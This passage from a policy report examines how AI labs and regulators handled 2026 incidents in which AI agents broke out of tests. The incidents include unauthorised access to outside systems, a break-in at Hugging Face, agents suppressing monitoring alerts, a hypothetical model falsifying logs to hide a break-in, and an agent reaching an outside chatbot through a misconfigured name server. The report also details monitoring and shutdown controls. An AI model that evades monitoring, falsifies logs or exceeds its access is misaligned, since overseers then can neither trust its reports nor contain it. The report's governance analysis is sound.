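On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts of past tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it, as Anthropic explained in September.

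The September assessment added a fourth case. An automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts without finding any more. The extended search was thorough, but the missed case shows how long an incident can go unnoticed. A reporting period of 72 hours or 15 days wouldn't have started for any of these cases until someone searched the records.

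Anthropic's four cases look less like critical safety incidents than OpenAI's. A configuration error had already connected the models to the internet, so they didn't have to subvert a control to get online. Although these cases, like OpenAI's, had real victims, the state laws don't require a report unless the models deceived Anthropic or physically hurt someone.

The public first heard about another incident on 4 August from an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

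Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests, the Indian Express reported.

All of these companies disclosed their incidents even though SB 53 didn't require it. But voluntary disclosure covers only what a company finds and chooses to publish. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a break-in that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May. Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

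### How the authorities responded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, misleadingly says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. The model was only in internal testing, which is why so few disclosure rules applied.

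California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the claims are public nuisance and deception, and doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

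California is pursuing the incident under general law after deciding that its specialised AI law didn't require a report. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether a company has released a model or whether the model deceived anyone. But a lawsuit four months later can't replace early notice, because it mainly serves to punish or correct what has already happened.

The complaint also mentions something that may be closer to a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The clause on deception covers subverting the developer's monitoring, and the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply if the agents did this during ordinary work. OpenAI would still have had to consider whether the agents used deception and whether catastrophic risk had materially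 increased. Any report to Cal OES would be confidential.

The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The companies' most obvious defence is the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before release.

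That defence may be stronger for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to sell, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to argue that testing it was development "prior to" release, at least on the Commission's view that later versions belong to the same model.

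The complaint that EU officials learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post doesn't by itself show a breach of the Code. OpenAI published the post one day after making the connection, and the Code allowed five days for a report. A signatory can disclose an incident publicly before reporting it to the AI Office and still meet the deadline.

### The example company's deadlines

The example company learns of the break-in on day 102, 13 May. For now it has no evidence that the model tried to deceive it, and the software firm is still operating normally.

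| Rule | Deadline | Does the duty arise? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger (24 hours) | 14 May, day 103 | No |
| Code, critical infrastructure (2 days) | 15 May, day 104 | No |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident (72 hours) | 16 May, day 105 | No, without deception |
| Code, serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 18 May, day 107 | Yes, if the duties apply before release |
| Code, death (10 days) | 23 May, day 112 | No |
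| SB 53, critical safety incident (15 days) | 28 May, day 117 | No, without deception |
| Code, serious harm or breach of rights (15 days) | 28 May, day 117 | Perhaps, if the files contain personal data |

The company therefore plans to report to the AI Office by 18 May, but not to either state. It would also have to tell the states if it had promised in its framework to report every escape from a test environment, because both states' laws require it to keep such promises.

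On day 110, 21 May, an engineer finds that the model altered its activity logs to hide the break-in from the company's monitoring software. This is now plausibly a critical safety incident. The company designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The case for increased catastrophic risk is stronger than it was for OpenAI, because the model can also give expert help with a biological weapon and the safeguards against misuse depend partly on the logs it falsified.

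If the company accepts this, New York's 72 hours run from the new discovery and end on 24 May, day 113. California's 15 days end on 5 June, day 125. A strict official might argue that the company discovered the incident on day 102, when it learned of the break-in, and that the California report is still due on 28 May. The safest course is to report to both states by 24 May and amend the reports later.

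The company should also tell the AI Office about the logs. If it sent its initial report on 18 May and hasn't resolved the incident, its first update is due by 15 June, the day it had planned to release the model.

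## What developers promise voluntarily

California and New York will hold the example company to whatever its framework promises, so what AI companies choose to put in writing matters a lot. The largest developers began publishing promises about dangerous capabilities in 2023, before any of the three laws applied to them, and have revised those promises several times since.

### The Seoul commitments

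In May 2024, sixteen companies made the same set of promises at a summit in South Korea, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code a year later. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

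Each company agreed to assess its models' risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which requires a company to stop development. It also has no exception for a company that is racing its competitors. But each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them later. A company that finds a dangerous ability during training could also keep training while it looks for a safeguard, since it hasn't yet established that none exists.

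The promise about informing governments is looser. Companies should share the details they withhold from the public with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but the promise sets no deadline and doesn't specifically require notice when a model crosses a threshold. The example company could tell the US government about its day-56 result a year later and still claim to have kept its promise.

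There was some reason for scepticism at the time. Four large developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

OpenAI, at least, needed to do little new work to meet the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the Preparedness Framework as the main evidence of how the company manages frontier risk, and OpenAI had published that framework five months before the summit.

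### How often companies test during training

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tied testing to "effective compute" in the first versions of their frameworks. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw operations, so a method that gets twice as much out of each operation doubles it. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

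If the example company runs its first test at 10^25 operations and doesn't improve its methods during the run, OpenAI's doubling rule would require tests on days 3, 6, 12, 23 and 46. Anthropic's fourfold rule would require them on days 3, 12 and 46, and Google's sixfold rule on days 3 and 17. Under each rule the next test is due after training ends on day 87, so none would catch the biological ability that appears on day 50 while training is still under way. OpenAI's rule requires the most tests, but the two it adds to Anthropic's schedule fall on days 6 and 23, when the model is still weak. The three-month limits add no tests because the run is too short.

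All three companies later loosened or dropped these intervals. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its time limit to six months because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter limit had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. The same update used general wording to replace both the figure of 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and the sixfold safety buffer below a threshold. Anthropic reasoned that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise buffer.

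Google DeepMind's February 2025 version refers to testing the most powerful models "regularly". OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025 and described a mix of automated tests, which it can run often, and slower studies by experts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no interval for testing a model during training.

Anthropic's 2024 argument is reasonable, since a team that spends all its time repeating a bad test has no time to write a better one. It justifies running fewer and better tests, but it doesn't explain having no schedule. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic adds that AI is moving too quickly for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could still promise to test every month without naming the tests.

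The companies may well test more often than they promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compared three early policies and found that companies typically planned to test during training as well as before and after deployment. The example company's fortnightly schedule is stricter than any of the policies' numerical intervals, and nothing in their later versions would prevent it.

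### Would Anthropic pause training?

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The promise was still there in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

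Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations alone.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

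Whether that is a good reason depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. If they would ignore it, a company that paused might only delay its own models by a few months. But a firm promise from Anthropic can make rivals more willing to slow down, because they can expect Anthropic to do the same. A promise that depends on competitors is also least useful when several companies are racing, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

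Anthropic still promises to delay in some narrow circumstances. The promises cover only a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress at a steady pace doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

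If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it promises to delay its own until it either loses its lead or can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a competitor only adopts one better safeguard, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

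This leaves out what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

The example company's model has crossed a biological threshold but hasn't automated AI research. If the company had copied Anthropic's 2026 policy, the result on day 56 wouldn't commit it to a delay. It would have to maintain the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, bug bounties and security for the weights. If it had copied the 2023 policy and those protections weren't ready, it would have had to pause.

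The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also made, because the Seoul promise not to develop a model doesn't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let it decide which risks are intolerable, and that it hasn't put any of its models' risks in that category. That may be right, but the promise constrains a company very little if the company can decide what is intolerable after looking at its competitors.

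### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on stopping

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model's danger after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed further development only if the rating was high or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development too for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

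Under that framework, a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon has High capability. Critical capability would require something like helping an expert create a dangerous new threat. The example company's model gives expert help with a biological weapon, which sounds like High capability, so OpenAI's rules would probably allow training to continue after day 56.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the 2025 changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks and a stronger requirement to minimise them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the framework's new structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI mostly didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards would work.

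Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option allowed it to keep training the model. In September 2025 the company added reviews of large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, so the framework now covers part of the period before release.

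The companies had begun making their commitments depend on competitors' behavior well before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

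### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

GPT-6 Astra was the first serious test of the promise to halt at Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the model might be rated Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before.

In between, OpenAI stopped much of its work, but not all. It said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also on hold until they had stronger isolation, but some training and evaluation already met the new security requirements.

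This can be consistent with the framework, because OpenAI only had to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company was writing the detailed requirements in the same weeks it needed them. The halt lasts only as long as OpenAI takes to write a standard and meet it, and OpenAI also judges whether the standard is good enough.

The August post has some much more specific rules. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all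 tests involving tools.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored this way because the company had underestimated the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

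Much of the new detail has appeared outside that framework. On 28 September, the day it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that a company should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases.

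卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, that a second member of the team writes a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the team running the training has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

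Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run needs an approved argument to continue, whereas the state laws let it continue unless the company's framework requires a stop. If the example company followed the guidelines and was doing reinforcement learning on day 56, an unexpected biological result could undermine its safety case and stop the run. If it was still pre-training, the guidelines wouldn't apply. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and says it is still working towards full safety cases.

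OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) covers the whole path from research to internal use to release. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. According to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors them whenever they run. If the evidence of safety is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release.

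EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use involving tools. The company had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments weren't enough to contain its best models.

OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An incident on 20 September suggests that giving the instruction may take longer than carrying it out. An agent working on a training task used a misconfigured name server to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was the most serious kind of alert, the company missed the 30-minute limit it had announced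 a month earlier. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

That was a substantial response to an agent asking a chatbot questions, and neither SB 53 nor any number in the Preparedness Framework clearly required it. It is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than most of the company's written statements.

### Whom the companies tell

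OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating within a day, months sooner than the example company has to tell any authority about its biological result. This disclosure was voluntary, as were developers' disclosures of that summer's break-ins. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if staff disagree, an internal safety advisory group decides. The company investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate.

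In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. The assessors aren't regulators, and telling them about a dangerous ability wouldn't be the same as telling Cal OES.

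Anthropic makes the firmest promises about publication. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some of those in internal use. It will also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. If the example company followed this rule and made that determination on day 90, when its engineers got access, the analysis would be due on day 120. The confidential summary for state regulators isn't due until day 180.

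But the 30-day rule covers only two dangers from internal models: misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The model's biological expertise wouldn't trigger the rule. Anything the model could do on day 56 wouldn't trigger it either, because staff hadn't started using the model yet. Anthropic may also redact a report, but it must disclose that it has done so.

Anthropic seems to have dropped one promise to tell the authorities. Its 2025 policy committed it to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed protections stronger than the basic level. The 2026 policy has no such commitment and instead offers more to the public and outside reviewers. Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

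### The promises beside the law

Companies can change these policies without anyone else's permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the safety advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

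Anthropic's rule on publication is stricter than the state laws, which give developers 30 days to publish a change. If the example company had adopted Anthropic's rule, management couldn't have waited until day 87 to disclose that on day 57 it had deleted its promise to suspend training.

| | Trigger | Test interval in training | Required action | Outside notice before release | Freedom to amend |
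|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds | None | Planned protections; delay only for models that automate AI research, and depending on competitors | Public reports every 3–6 months; 30 days for some internal models | Board approval; publication by the effective date |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High or Critical capability | No fixed interval | At Critical, safeguards during development; halt until specified | No fixed duty | Leadership decides |
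| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Critical capability levels | "Regularly" | Response plan and safety review | Aims to tell government of unmitigated, material risk | Company decides |
| SB 53 | Thresholds the company chooses | None | Whatever the framework promises | Summaries on internal use, quarterly by default | Publication and reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | Thresholds the company chooses | None | Whatever the framework promises, in more detail | Quarterly summaries on internal use | Publication and reasons within 30 days |
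| EU Code | Company's own measurable risk tiers | "Appropriate" trigger points | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | Framework within five business days; test results by release | Must stay state of the art; AI Office gets changes within five business days |

The table leaves out OpenAI's guidelines from September and its procedures from August and November, which are stricter than its 2025 framework. If OpenAI included them in a framework it publishes under SB 53, California could enforce them, and OpenAI's row in the table would look quite different.

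### Does enforcement make promises more reliable, or vaguer?

SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" the framework it publishes. Supporters can argue that the threat of a penalty will make the company keep its word. A sceptic would answer that the company will promise less, since the state does not penalise it for promises it never made.

Fifty-four days after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the promise to pause. The law probably wasn't the main reason, although the rewrite is the sceptic's best evidence. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and the law's duty doesn't directly enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company didn't need to weaken the policy to avoid a penalty for breaking it. It might have worried that California would treat an unkept promise in any public document as a misleading statement,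 but competition, its stated reason, is a plausible explanation on its own.

The companies also began using vaguer wording well before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024, Google DeepMind dropped its numbers in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. They could have been anticipating regulation, since California had already debated the much stricter SB 1047. But Anthropic's complaint about its three-month schedule reads as though the company had tried to follow it.

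Developers can change these promises shortly before they have to keep them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those protections. It explained that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. That may be true, but a company that can redefine a standard a week before having to meet it is only loosely bound, and it could still do this under SB 53.

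Anthropic's policy has become more exact about what the company will publish but less exact about when it will stop. The 2026 version sets a 30-day reporting deadline for some internal models and requires the company to give the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Trust the power to request an outside review.

Since SB 53, companies have split their promises between documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, a voluntary Preparedness Framework, and a growing number of posts that contain its most demanding rules, including the 30-minute limit, the vetoes and the 35-second stop. The compliance document is much vaguer about internal models. This would be consistent with lawyers being careful about the document the state can enforce and engineers being free to be specific elsewhere. Having a separate compliance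 document also has an innocent explanation, because SB 53 and the EU's Code both prescribe topics that the voluntary frameworks weren't written to cover.

There isn't much evidence yet for the supporters' view. The clearest evidence would be a company keeping a promise that set it back because it feared a penalty. OpenAI's slowdown in August certainly set it back, but it came weeks after its models had broken into another company, and wanting to avoid a second break-in explains the slowdown at least as well as SB 53 does. Enforcement might still matter when a promise is unpopular inside a company and nobody outside is watching, but such cases are hard to observe.

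The EU's Code has had a more visible effect on what companies write. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he found this "entirely unpersuasive". Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of four risks for which every signatory to its safety chapter must define tiers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now includes a manipulation tier, although the company still decides how much manipulation is acceptable.

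## How a breach would be discovered and penalised

In its framework, the example company promises to run a biological test every 14 days and to suspend training within 24 hours of a positive result. On day 56 its managers could break that promise by cancelling the test because it would slow the run, or by running it, getting a positive result and training past the 24-hour deadline. Either would breach the California and New York laws, and the proof would be a gap in a test log or a few messages between managers. Neither state sends inspectors to look for such evidence.

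### False and misleading statements

A company that keeps quiet about a missed test doesn't breach the ban on false statements, but the ban can apply once the company has to describe what it did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. If the example company writes in June that it tested every fortnight, it adds a false statement to the original breach.

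The ban also covers statements about models that nobody outside the company can use. A summary sent to Cal OES could break it, and so could an April blog post praising the company's testing schedule. But an official couldn't tell from either one that day 56 is missing. The ban's main benefit may be that the company's lawyers ask for the test log before the company publishes anything.

Both states exempt a statement that the company made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A compliance officer who relied on a dashboard that wrongly showed the test as complete could probably use this exception. An officer who never asked whether the test was complete might also have acted in good faith, but would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable.

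The exception applies only to statements. A company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a test has still failed to comply with it, although a court could take the mistake into account when setting the penalty.

Both states prohibit every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses mention only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore mislead the public about its model without risking a penalty under either act.

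### Employees who report a breach

The staff who run the tests are the most likely to notice that one is missing. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes a protected report, or from using a contract to prevent the report. A covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The biologist who was due to run the test on day 56 almost certainly qualifies for whistleblower protection. An engineer who manages the chips' job queue and saw the test disappear from it probably doesn't. A freelance contractor doesn't qualify either, because a contractor isn't an employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

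A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Skipping a promised test is a violation, so the biologist wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous. If the developer promised no particular tests in its framework, the biologist would have to argue that training an untested model is itself a specific and substantial danger.

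The engineer has some protection too, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for employees outside the covered group who report violations. That law is much less useful when the framework is vague, since there may be no violation to report.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the developer's own reports. An employee who wants to be sure of SB 53's protection should therefore go to the attorney general.

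SB 53's whistleblower rules apply more clearly to unreleased models than most of the law does. They use the term "foundation models", which has no compute threshold, so an employee who reports a danger on day 20 of a training run doesn't have to determine whether the company has a frontier model yet. The company must still be a frontier developer, but it probably qualifies because of its plans for the run.

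Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. If the biologist files a report on day 57, the first update might arrive on day 88, the day after training ends. The board might not see the report until the end of June, two weeks after the planned release. If only four people knew about the cancelled test, the biologist would be easy to identify even without a name on the report.

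An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists whistleblower protections and outside audits among the provisions left out of the final deal. Staff in the example company's Manhattan office would have to rely on general employment law, which the Act leaves intact.

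Illinois's protections for employees begin on 1 January 2027. The state requires an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 contains the same requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents the Illinois channel as going further.

### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but a skipped test isn't an incident, and the public wouldn't know about it. Even when there is an incident, outsiders often can't answer the reporting form's questions about it.

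This route works better when a model does something visible outside the company, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A victim's report can start an investigation that uncovers a missed test, but only after the harm has happened.

### Outside audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require an outside check of a developer's compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

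An audit is the most promising way to discover a breach involving an unreleased model. Illinois largely copied its framework duty from California and New York, where the duty covers models still inside the company. An auditor checking whether the example company had followed its framework would have good reason to ask for all six fortnightly test results, and would then find that one was missing.

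The audit would come too late to affect the training run. The example run takes place in 2027, before audits begin. Even if the company repeated the run a year later, an annual audit might not find a test skipped in March 2028 until early 2029. The company would then have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

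The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and, if it hasn't, explain each deviation. Under the rule as Levi and colleagues describe it, an auditor who considers one missed test minor could find substantial compliance and perhaps never mention the test. A week of forbidden training would be much harder to treat as minor.

Illinois can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

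### California's voluntary assessments

California also has a new audit law, but it is much weaker. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

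Even if the example company hired such an organisation, the state might not learn about day 56. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it doesn't have to report what it found at a particular developer.

SB 813 is also a poor fit for models in training, because its designation criteria refer to a system or model "in operation". That phrase could cover a model that engineers use every day, but it may not cover a half-trained checkpoint. A company could still voluntarily commission an audit of its training runs. One incentive is that in a lawsuit over harm, a court must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

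### Subpoenas and the Commission's powers

Once the authorities suspect a breach, they can demand evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and California later issued its own. The Iowa Attorney General led 15 states in asking OpenAI to preserve relevant records and not to punish whistleblowers. Preserving records matters because SB 53 does not generally require developers to keep test logs. It requires them to keep information for five years only if they redact it from a published document.

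The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to get a full account of what happened in testing.

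The European Commission can evaluate a model if documents alone aren't enough to assess compliance. It can also fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers, even if it can't prove the original breach.

Documents are more useful than an evaluation in May for establishing whether anyone tested a checkpoint of the example company's model on day 56, because the evaluation can only measure what the model can do at the time. The Commission could compare the test dates planned in the company's framework under the Code with the results it receives.

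The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the provider to withdraw it. This has little immediate effect on a model that isn't yet on sale, although a company planning a June launch might answer questions in April to avoid losing it. The company could object that the Act doesn't yet cover its model. The Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may test that defence.

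### What a breach would cost

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) also has the attorney general bring the case, and sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the penalties cover missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework.

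These sums are small compared with the cost of training. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the example company's 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour, so $1 million pays for five hours of training. It would cover a full day only if the price fell below 42 cents per chip-hour.

| | Maximum penalty | Who seeks or imposes it | Equivalent chip time |
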